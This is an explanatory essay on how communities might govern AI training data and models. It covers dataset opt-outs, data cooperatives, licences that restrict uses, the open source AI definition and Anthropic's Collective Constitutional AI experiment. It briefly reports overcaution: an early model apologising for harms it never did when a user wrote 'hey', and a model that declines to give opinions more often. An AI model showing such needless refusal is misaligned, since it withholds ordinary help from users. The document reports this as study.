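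BigCode, an open project that builds models that write computer code, offers a tool called *Am I in The Stack?* that lets individual programmers check whether its training dataset, The Stack, contains their code and request its removal. The removal applies to later versions of the dataset, so it can keep the code out of future models but does not change existing ones. A programmer who objects to one use of the model, such as writing malware, can only withdraw from the dataset altogether. Ding and colleagues criticise such tools for putting the burden on individuals while giving them no influence over how developers build the model or what it produces.

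Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, has tried two different arrangements for recorded speech. Mozilla says the older one, Common Voice, has had 750,000 contributors in more than 300 languages. It is a public dataset released under CC0, a Creative Commons tool with which people give up their rights to a work as far as the law allows. Contributors decide once, when they choose to record themselves. After that, neither they nor Mozilla can use the licence to forbid anything, whether charitable or commercial. A good reason to accept this is that small languages attract little commercial investment, and a free dataset lets anyone build speech tools for them without asking each contributor for permission.

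The newer arrangement, Mozilla Data Collective, lets people share datasets while keeping ownership and choosing the licence, which could include rules on the models that others train. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that owners can now approve or refuse individual requests for access, and that a system for setting prices is coming. The Mozilla Foundation says that owners will receive the whole licence fee and that downloaders will pay a further 5 per cent to the platform.

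Mozilla Data Collective provides less collective control than its name suggests. The owner of a dataset is whoever registers and uploads it, which may be a university or a company. The speakers on the recordings get no vote. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, an article supporting the platform, argues that licences and governance should follow the wishes of both dataset owners and the people who contributed speech. Under the platform's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the owner must guarantee that it holds all the necessary rights and consents, that the dataset infringes nobody's rights, and that it collected the data ethically and treated contributors fairly. But the terms do not require the owner to give the speakers a say in the licence. A village that wants a say over recordings a university has uploaded must therefore rely on any agreement it made with the university.

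Owners also have to enforce their licences themselves. Mozilla may suspend a downloader's account, but it accepts no duty to monitor downloaders or act against them. A licence that forbids surveillance is of little use to a small language association that cannot find out who is breaking it or pay for a lawsuit.

Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) require anyone who downloads a dataset to ensure that model outputs generated using it contain no personal data, unauthorised copyrighted material or unlawful speech, among other things. However, Mozilla wrote that rule and can change the terms at its sole discretion.

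Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has the furthest-reaching arrangement. It collected recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and holds them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku sees itself as looking after the recordings for the people they came from rather than owning them, and it can refuse developers whose projects would not benefit Māori. It also used the recordings to build its own speech recognition tools. Because it operates those tools, it can refuse uses of the model as well as uses of the data. Individual speakers do not vote on each request, so their influence depends on how accountable the broadcaster is to its community.

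Perry and colleagues describe a related practice in which Indigenous communities attach labels to their data that state who has authority over it and what the community permits. These labels put the community's consent before the individual's, so one willing member cannot give away what belongs to the whole community. The drawback is that a member who would gladly share may have to accept the community's refusal.

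Contributors' bargaining power also depends on how easily a developer could find the same material elsewhere. A company that wants choral singing and dislikes Serpentine's terms can hire another choir for a weekend. Good recordings of te reo Māori are much scarcer, so a refusal from Te Hiku is harder for a developer to work around. The 40 outsiders probably have little bargaining power unless they are the only people in the pool who translate into one of the nine languages the campaign wants.

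### Withdrawing data after training

A contributor who changes her mind after training can ask the owner of the dataset to delete her files, but deleting them does nothing to the model. The reason lies in how training works. A computer adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Let wₜ be the weights before step t and xₜ the examples the computer uses in that step. In its simplest form, the step is:

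wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, xₜ)

Here g measures how the model's error on those examples changes as each weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose one choir's recordings are used in training step 500 of 10,000. An engineer cannot remove their influence by reversing that step's correction to the weights, because each later step built on the weights from the step before it. Without the recordings, every later correction would have been slightly different. In practice, the same recordings are also used in many steps. The finished model therefore has no separate part containing the choir's influence that someone could remove.

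The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the withdrawn work. This looks feasible for the choral models, because the dataset card gives each recording a session code and marks the takes that IRCAM used for training. Engineers could leave out one choir's session and retrain on the rest. The translators could go back to the model they downloaded and repeat only their own training on a smaller pool. But if the downloaded model had already learned from an outsider's published translations, that influence would remain. The developer of a very large model is unlikely to repeat months of training for one person, so contributors can usually hope, at most, to have their work left out of the next version.

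Engineers can also train an existing model further so that it stops producing anything recognisable from the withdrawn work. This might satisfy a soloist who has heard her voice in an advertisement, but it is hard to prove that nothing of her singing remains in the model. A system assembled from contributors' separate models avoids this problem, but only if the developers build it that way from the start.

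Data protection law offers limited help. The soloists' mandate lets Serpentine's company exercise the soloists' rights over recordings in which they could be identified. But Perry and colleagues point out that the law may give a community no meaningful say over a trained model if it can't be used to identify anyone. Most choir members sang as part of a group, so their position is weaker than the soloists'.

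A contract can fill some of the gaps left by law and technology if contributors agree on it before they hand over their work. It might require the developer to retrain the model once a year without the work of anyone who has left, delete it when the licence expires, or ask contributors again before using it for a new purpose. *Revising research practices for singing data collection* recommends that researchers consider how long singers should stay involved with a dataset and how much authority they have over its licensing, use and access. Duration matters because a singer who agrees to an exhibition cannot foresee everything people will want from a choral model ten years later.

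Such promises bind the people who made them and become much less useful once copies of the model have spread. The choral licence makes recall harder, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for users who follow their terms. A licensee who publishes a choral model under CC BY-NC-SA, as Serpentine requires, gives its recipients a permission that Serpentine cannot later cancel, even if all 15 choirs ask it to. The translators could keep withdrawal possible by selling only access to their model and never releasing its weights. They would then need a host that retrains the model when they ask and deletes the old copy.

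## Restricting uses and keeping software open: licences and open-source foundations

Keeping the weights private prevents translators outside the cooperative from inspecting the model, improving it or adapting it to more languages. Suppose some of the 300 members want to publish the model and hand it to an open-source foundation, a non-profit that looks after software anyone may use and change. Such a foundation usually owns a project's name and other assets, so that no single contributor can take control of them, and gives developers a way to decide the project's technical direction. The Linux Foundation hosts projects such as the Linux operating system and PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training models, although Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, owns its trademark. The Open Source Initiative instead approves licences and maintains the definition of open source that they must meet.

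Members who want to forbid political advertising would soon run into that definition.

### The rule on fields of endeavour

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria for open-source licences. The fifth bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth bars restrictions on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. A licence that prohibited political parties from using the translators' model would break the fifth criterion, and one that prohibited using it for political advertising would break the sixth. The cooperative could still choose either licence, but its model would not be open source in the Initiative's sense.

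The Initiative says the sixth criterion is meant to keep commercial users in the community. That reason has little bearing on a ban on harassment, for example, which people can commit with or without a commercial motive. A better argument is that bans outlast the circumstances that justified them. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, some people still had copies under the old licence, and their modified versions had to carry the same ban. Bans also accumulate, because a developer who combines twenty programs, each with its own list of forbidden uses, has to obey all twenty lists, and so does everyone who uses the result.

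Others think AI needs a different rule. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) proposed licences that turn ethical guidelines into legally enforceable conditions on its use. The case is stronger for a generative model than for most software, because the same model can translate novels and write fake news reports, and its makers cannot supervise how people use their copies. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger Together*, point out that some open-source licences already pass obligations from user to user. The GPL, for example, requires people who distribute a modified program to share their changes on the same terms. A licence can pass on a ban on certain uses in the same way, so the dispute is about which obligations it should carry.

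In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative replies that responsible use, including regulation, is "a separate conversation", and that its rules do not stop developers from following ethical principles. This is true of operators, because the sixth criterion limits only what a licence may forbid. A company that runs an open-source model on its own machines can still refuse to write campaign leaflets for clients. But once people have downloaded the model, the Initiative's approach leaves harmful uses to the law. That works for fraud, which is already illegal, but does not help a community that objects to political advertising, which is usually lawful.

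### How the Open Source Initiative defined open-source AI

When the Open Source Initiative turned to AI in 2022, it kept the rule. It started from the view that AI needed at least the same freedoms as software, and asked what developers would have to release for people to exercise those freedoms. By its own account, it first proposed to finish defining open source AI in 2025. Its partners feared that by then companies would make the term meaningless or European regulators would define it themselves, so the board set a deadline of October 2024.

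Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa drafted the freedoms to use, study, modify and share an AI system. In early 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one system. One group examined BLOOM, a language model built by volunteer researchers, and another examined Meta's Llama 2. The volunteers voted on which components people need to exercise the four freedoms. Based on the vote totals, the training code and weights were among the required components, but training datasets were only "maybe required".

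The organisers then set the cutoff for required components just above "maybe required". They admit this was arbitrary, and say they wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the datasets would include models that were plainly not open. Volunteers tried the draft on 13 systems, but most could not finish their reviews because they could not find the necessary documents. The board approved version 1.0 in October 2024.

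The Initiative's account reports more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) reports over 100 participants from 27 countries, perhaps because it includes people who only attended workshops. The consultation was broad for a technical definition by either count, but the volunteers voted on components. The organisers had asked the workshops what the freedom to use should mean for AI, which assumed that this freedom should exist. One of the Initiative's earlier online sessions, with Contractor and McDuff among the speakers, did discuss whether licences that ban harmful uses should count as open source, but there is no record of a vote on that question.

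Under the Open Source Initiative's finished definition, people must be able to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". They may require others to release modified versions on the same terms.

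The trial reviews show that permission and disclosure are separate requirements. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, failed because its developer had not released the required components. BLOOM had the components but failed because its licence forbids certain uses, and it would have passed under a different licence. The Initiative classes a model as open source only if it meets both requirements.

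### The dispute over training data

The most contentious part of the definition was that it did not require developers to publish all their training data. Critics regard the data as AI's equivalent of source code, the text that programmers write and edit. They argue that without the data, nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for bias and security flaws.

The Initiative rejects the comparison because developers usually modify a model by training it further, and they don't need the original data to do that. It also sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that the law lets them pass on freely. They must list where to find data that is public but not theirs to redistribute, and data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee. They must describe data they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that another hospital could assemble a similar set from its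 own patients. The Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Copyright also varies by country. For instance, Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*, so a dataset that is legal to share in one place may be illegal in another.

The Initiative also mentions Indigenous knowledge, which communities may protect in ways that don't fit open licences. A group such as Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, could therefore let a developer train an open-source model on its recordings without letting anyone else have the files. But it could not then refuse uses of the model that would harm Māori, because under the definition everyone must be free to use an open-source model for any purpose.

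A year after the release, FOSS Force (2025) asked two early critics whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Amanda Brock, who runs the advocacy group OpenUK, would keep separate definitions for software, data and models, and avoids the phrase "open source AI" where she can. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, said that most AI companies did not accept the Initiative as an authority, and called Meta the most glaring example. He also noted that "openwashing", or calling something open source when it is not, was still a problem despite a definition meant to reduce it.

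The definition remains in place but unsettled. The Initiative scheduled a first *Open Source AI Salon* for 21 October 2026 to examine the definition's impact and shape how it is applied in practice. The Initiative presented the event as the start of a series in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published in November. On 1 December, when the Initiative published *ATO 2026* (2026), its website still listed version 1.0 of the definition.

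A group can publish a model without the Open Source Initiative's approval, but if it bans some uses, it loses the "open source" label and may lose legal advantages too. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties, and the Initiative's staff argue that hidden limits on use contradict the reasons for those exemptions. If regulators agree, a community that wants to ban a use will have to weigh the ban against additional legal duties.

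### The BLOOM licence

BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, accepted that trade. Pistilli and colleagues recount that it brought together more than 1,000 volunteer researchers between May 2021 and July 2022. The volunteers wrote an ethical charter by consensus, committing themselves to openness and to individual and collective responsibility. To reconcile the two, they released BLOOM under a use-restricting licence, which lets people copy the model but forbids listed uses.

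The project first considered forbidding commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the group dropped the idea because it could not clearly define commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often affected the risk of harm less than its other features did. The drafters instead listed banned applications, drawing on the model card (a document that describes a model's abilities and limits), participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act.

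The licence BigScience (2022) adopted lists 13 forbidden uses. Users may not use BLOOM to break the law, exploit minors, harass or impersonate people, or spread verifiably false information to harm others. They also may not use it for medical advice, for asylum or law enforcement decisions, or for fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They must disclose that a machine wrote the text. The list does not restrict commercial use, which the Initiative says its field-of-endeavour rule is meant to protect, but the licence still breaks that rule by forbidding other uses.

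The participants seem to have settled the list by discussion. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the BigScience member yjernite describes the licence as the product of "several conversations" among many of them. None of these accounts mentions a ballot on the individual bans or a formal role for the people who would later use the model. Outsiders could comment once the licence existed. In the same thread, a researcher objected that the disclosure rule threatened linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. The technique might help people get past censors, but not if the text must be labelled as machine-generated. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with the others, but the thread contains no decision.

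The bans follow the model from one user to the next. Suppose a university fine-tunes BLOOM and publishes its version. A company then trains a smaller model to imitate the university's, using text that the university's model generated, and a newspaper uses the smaller model through a website. The university has to put the bans into its own licence as enforceable terms. The company's model counts as a derivative even if it contains none of BLOOM's weights, because the licence covers models trained to perform similarly on BLOOM's output. Offering a model over the internet counts as distribution, so the company has to bind the newspaper too. Anyone along the chain can add conditions, but nobody can drop the original 13. (Whether people obey them is a separate matter.)

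These terms apply a group's decision to people outside the group, but they also make the decision hard to revise. The licence grants permission irrevocably, so BigScience could add a ban to a later release but could not impose it on people who already hold BLOOM under the old terms. It is also unclear who could lift a ban, because the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration that wound down in 2022.

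In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project explains that some bans reflected BLOOM's technical limits and others reflected ethical or legal concerns. The ban on medical advice is probably due partly to the limits of a 2022 model. If a hospital trained a much better descendant of BLOOM to interpret test results, the ban would still apply. The Berkeley licence created the same problem, which counts in favour of the Initiative's rule. A licence could address this by giving each ban an expiry date or naming a body that can lift it, but BLOOM's licence does neither.

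### Who writes the bans

RAIL, a group that promotes "responsible AI licences", helped to draft BLOOM's licence. It soon adapted the text, including BigScience's list of banned uses, for other models with few changes and called it OpenRAIL-M. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) explains that "OpenRAIL" describes licences that allow unlimited use, modification and sharing apart from the listed bans, which anyone sharing the model must pass on. Developers who adopt OpenRAIL-M therefore accept restrictions that came out of BigScience's discussions without having taken part in them.

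Other developers write their own lists of banned uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) compared the terms for BLOOM, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* and found that all three forbid harassment, in different words. A company can write a use-restricting licence as easily as a collective can, so the presence of bans doesn't show who helped decide them.

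McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1 per cent carried use restrictions and 61.5 per cent had open-source licences. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 per cent of 1.7 million is more than 650,000. Roughly 79,000 models therefore had use restrictions. The researchers, some of whom helped create these licences, describe adoption as growing, but they also cite their own earlier finding that the share had passed 20 per cent about 18 months after mid-2022. If the two figures are comparable, the number of restricted models may have grown while their share fell.

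Developers can also change the licence terms between releases. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, first came out with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and then restored the restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits any use. A dataset's licence can also affect the models trained on it. The Dolma dataset's original licence banned some uses, and McDuff and colleagues say that switching to a permissive one made it possible to release OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma, without restrictions. OLMo later passed the Initiative's trial review. In each of these cases, the developer chose the licence.

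### What the Linux Foundation's AI bodies decide

The Linux Foundation's AI work has so far not included votes on what a model may do, although foundations already run elections and committees for shared software. PyTorch gives developers tools to build models for any purpose. The foundation's Model Openness Framework lists the components of an AI system and helps people judge how much of a system a developer has released, but it doesn't cover what others may do with the system. The Open Source Initiative used a draft of the framework for the votes on its definition.

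The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) on 9 December 2025. It deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, and began with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a program for building and running agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for the file that gives coding agents instructions for a software project. None of these projects is a generative model, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept control of their own generative models.

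The Agentic AI Foundation grew quickly, announcing 97 new members in early 2026. Companies hold its most senior memberships. According to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*, technical steering committees rather than funders set the projects' plans. If so, the people who decide are mostly engineers deciding technical questions. Nothing in the foundation's announcements suggests that anyone votes on what a model may be used for.

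Technical decisions can still affect what models do. For example, the designers of a protocol could require an agent to ask its user before sending an email. This would make some harmful uses harder, but it would apply equally to a charity's newsletter and a political party's campaign. AGENTS.md comes closer to a use rule, because a project can use the file to tell coding agents what they must not touch. However, each project writes its own instructions, and the foundation maintains only the convention.

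The foundation's commitment to open source also limits what its members can decide. If they voted to ban the use of goose in political campaigns and wrote the ban into its licence, the program would no longer be open source as the Initiative defines it. Of the groups discussed here, only BigScience, a temporary research project, decided what people may do with a generative model, and its decision meant that BLOOM was not open source.

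### The translators' choice of licence

The translators can't choose freely, because they started from somebody else's model. If that model was BLOOM, they have to pass on the 13 bans and cannot release their version as open source. They could still allow campaign leaflets that disclose the use of a machine and break none of the other bans. The cooperative could also add a ban. If the original licence requires modified versions to be shared on the same terms, the translators may be unable to add bans. A permissive licence such as MIT would let them restrict their own version or leave it open.

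If the licence is permissive and the members want to publish their model as open source, they would have to let anyone who downloads it use it for political advertising. They would also have to describe their pool of translations, including confidential client work that they cannot share. Even then, the model might not meet the Initiative's definition, because a skilled person could not build an equivalent system without knowing how the original model's developers trained it. If those developers never disclosed this, the cooperative could publish its weights for any use but could not supply the missing information.

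Open release would still leave the members some control over the cooperative's name. The Open Source Definition allows a licence to require that modified versions carry a different name, and the cooperative, or a foundation acting for it, could register its name as a trademark. The members could then refuse to let a political party present its leaflets as the cooperative's work. The Holly+ token holders had roughly this power. It would satisfy members who mainly fear for the cooperative's reputation, but not those who think that machines should not write political advertising at all.

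If a collective wants to ban political advertising, a use-restricting licence is the only way to attach the ban to published weights. But the members would have to decide what counts as political advertising before anyone downloads the model. If they forgot to exempt a charity's appeal before a referendum, they could correct the next version, but the charity might be using a copy that someone else had modified and passed on with the old wording. They would also lose contributors who work only on open-source projects.

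Since the members are still arguing about the leaflets, they would do better to keep the model on their host's machines for now. They can then put a ban in their client contracts, try it for a year, and change it at a meeting if it covers too much. They could still publish the model later.

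## Turning public votes into a model's rules: Collective Constitutional AI

A ban in the translators' client contracts limits what clients may order, but the model would still write a campaign leaflet for anyone who asked. To change the model, the members would have to get their decision into its training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried something like this. They asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, turned the most widely accepted answers into a constitution, and trained a language model on it.

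*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Anthropic's earlier post, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), is shorter but describes what went wrong more frankly. The people who ran the experiment wrote both, and they also published the anonymised votes and their code. They made judgement calls at nearly every stage and tried to list them all, so readers can see how much of the "public" constitution came from the public.

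### Recruiting the participants

The staff first had to decide which public to ask. They considered advertising on social media, asking their own contacts, and starting from affinity groups such as Black in AI. They settled on 1,002 adults whom a survey company selected to represent the United States by age, gender, income and geography. The company's data did not allow them to balance the sample by race.

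They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in unscreened pilots had sent in confused or irrelevant statements. To get in, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter required much more than having heard of it. The sample may therefore have resembled the country in age and income but not in interest in AI.

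Participants voted in Polis, the online tool that Serpentine later used with its choirs. They could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and add their own. The staff changed the tool so that nobody could add a statement before casting 30 votes, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. An average of 34 fits the number of votes per statement, or perhaps a larger number of participants before the staff removed invalid ones.

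To show what a suitable statement looked like, the staff wrote 21 "seed statements", seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. At least nine of the seeds reappear in the finished constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine had come from Anthropic's constitution, and one clause, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical in the two documents. This gives some reason to doubt the argument, made in both accounts, that the seeds probably made no material difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

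The participants voted for these statements and might have proposed similar ones without help. But the tool's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), warn in their paper *Polis* that early statements tend to collect more votes than later ones.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis identifies statements that people accept even when they disagree about much else. In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used it to discuss whether Uber should operate there. Small and colleagues report that voters split into groups for and against Uber, but that both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers.

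The software records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups. It uses only the votes, not the participants' age or party or the wording of the statements.

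Next, it estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

Here "agree" is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement, and "votes" is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. A pass therefore lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop two early agreements from looking like unanimous support. Huang and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus".

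Suppose the 300 translators use Polis, and their votes on a long list of statements divide them into groups of 240 and 60. Rule A would let the model write political advertising for any client who pays. Rule B would require a label on all political advertising the model writes. Every member votes either for or against each rule.

| | Agree, group of 240 | Agree, group of 60 | Share of all members | Score |
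|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 200 | 12 | 71% | 0.17 |
| Rule B | 160 | 42 | 67% | 0.46 |

The scores come from these sums:

Rule A: (201 / 242) × (13 / 62) ≈ 0.83 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17

Rule B: (161 / 242) × (43 / 62) ≈ 0.67 × 0.69 ≈ 0.46

Majority voting ranks rule A first, by 212 votes to 202. The Polis score ranks rule B first, because four fifths of the smaller group reject rule A. The designers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. It presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

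The drawback of this protection is that the 60 people in the smaller group count for as much as the 240 in the larger one. One more supporter in the smaller group would raise rule B's score by about 2.3 per cent, compared with only 0.6 per cent for one more in the larger group. A member of the larger group might reasonably object that her vote matters less because more people agree with her.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 300 translators in one group, the scores would have been 0.71 for rule A and 0.67 for rule B, and rule A would have won again. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, there is no single right way to find opinion groups. A pass mark that suits one vote may also be far too high for another, because a statement with 85 per cent support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups but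 only 0.44 if there are five.

Small and colleagues also advise against using Polis for narrow yes-or-no questions, and give "Should we ban all guns?" as a bad prompt. The translators could use Polis to find out what they agree on about political work, but they would still need an ordinary vote to decide whether to ban it.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 clauses

CIP moderated the American statements alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, but rewrote some so that it could keep them. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence saying that the AI should never sexually harass users. Of the 1,127 statements, 275 remained. Neither account gives the number removed for each reason.

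Some of the removed statements made sense but asked for things that this kind of training could not deliver. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity. Another wanted to bar people with a criminal record from using it, which is up to whoever controls access. CIP had good technical reasons to drop such statements, but doing so meant that the public could influence only how the model answered, not who might use it or for what business.

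The staff then had to set a pass mark for the statements, whose scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. This put the pass mark at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent support in each of the two opinion groups Polis had found. The translators' rule B, at 0.46, would have fallen well short. The staff matched the number of ideas because they knew the training worked with a constitution of roughly that size. This was sensible for avoiding a failed training run, but it is a strange way to decide how much agreement a public rule needs. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, less popular statements would have become rules for the public's model.

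The pass mark excluded ideas that few people liked, such as making the AI an ordained minister, and ideas that divided the groups. Two of the seed statements asked whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights or the other way round, and neither passed. The constitution therefore has no clause that settles the question, but the model will still have to respond when users ask about taxes and vaccination. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest marking such points in the text as contested instead of dropping them.

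Huang and colleagues found little disagreement among participants, which they see as an encouraging sign of common ground that could guide AI across partisan lines. They measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed, so an even split gives 1 and unanimity gives 0. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85 per cent agreed, 10 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. They may be right about common ground, but many of the statements were very general, and almost nobody opposes an AI that is respectful or honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

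Three staff members then merged similar statements, working separately and settling their differences by discussion. Training draws clauses at random, so an idea that appears in several clauses comes up more often. The staff did not want an idea to count more just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic's own constitution does repeat itself, using the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic concedes that keeping the public's duplicate statements would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right choice.

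Finally, the staff reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, since the training uses that form. This barely changed the meaning of some statements, such as "AI should be respectful", which became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but it changed prohibitions more. Participants had said that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Under the corresponding instruction, the model chooses the response that least encourages racism or sexism, so it still chooses one when both are racist.

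The finished constitution had 75 clauses, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. Some of the 75 conflict, such as one that favours going along with a user's questions "without filter" and another that rules out advice on how to commit unlawful acts. The staff set no priorities among the clauses and left the trade-offs to the model. The participants also had no chance to approve or reject the document as a whole.

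### How a model learns from a constitution

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the training method in *Constitutional AI*. They chose the initial principles themselves in what they called "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

The researchers start with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it outputs a critique stating that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. They instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. They can repeat the cycle several times, drawing a principle at random for each round. After doing this for many requests, they fine-tune a model on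 the final versions so that it gives the better answer straight away.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many harmful requests, and an AI judge picks the answer that better fits a principle from the constitution. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, a separate program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

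No human labels answers as harmful in this process, but the preference model also learns from people's judgments of which answers are more helpful. The public's clauses therefore shaped only part of the training, and Anthropic had to decide how much that part should count. Its first attempts gave harmlessness too much weight. When someone typed "hey", an early model apologised for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, although it had not given any. Anthropic reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until the models behaved more normally. Participants did not vote on this decision, which probably affected ordinary conversations more than most of the 75 clauses did.

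Anthropic adds that its team might not have managed the training without working very closely with the method's original developers, and the translators have no such developers to ask.

### What changed in the model

The staff trained two models of the same size as Claude Instant, a smaller Claude model. Huang and colleagues call the one trained with the public's constitution the Public model and the one trained with Anthropic's the Standard model. Everything else was the same, including the data, the settings and the number of training steps, so the constitutions should account for any difference between the models.

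To keep everything else the same, Anthropic trained both models on the same set of harmful requests, even though some of the public's clauses had little to do with them. A model can't learn much from a clause about adapting to people with disabilities, for example, if hardly any of the requests involve disability. Anthropic calls the shared set "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, by the staff's own count. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and over half its clauses encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour. Anthropic's clause against seeming to offer medical expertise had no close match in the public's version. Nine seed statements ended up in the public constitution, so some of the overlap may reflect what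 the staff had shown the participants.

Changing the constitution did not affect the models' abilities. The Public model scored 72.3 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and the Standard model scored 72.4. On school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively.

The two models differed most clearly on social bias. The BBQ test includes questions that the model doesn't have enough information to answer, and measures whether it falls back on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The gap was especially large for disability, which fits the public's clause on the subject. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small. With only two models, the comparison can't show how much the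 scores would vary if the staff retrained each one.

The political results are harder to interpret. The researchers asked both models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of different political groups. Both models answered more like liberals than conservatives, and the public's constitution did not measurably change this. But the Public model matched every group two to three percentage points less well than the Standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the public's request for impartiality made the model's answers less like the public's own.

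People also chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On helpfulness, the Public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8, which is not a significant difference. On harmlessness, they scored 0 and 22, a difference that was only just significant and favoured Anthropic's constitution. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The 2023 post had reported no significant differences, and the abstract of the 2024 paper still calls the models equivalent on this measure. (A table in the paper labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

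CIP called the results "a success" and said it was more excited about the process than the model. That emphasis seems right. The staff showed that statements from the public can be used to train a working model with slightly different behaviour.

### Whether the model followed the public's principles

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. A model can score well on tests of mathematics and social bias without following a clause about admitting its flaws.

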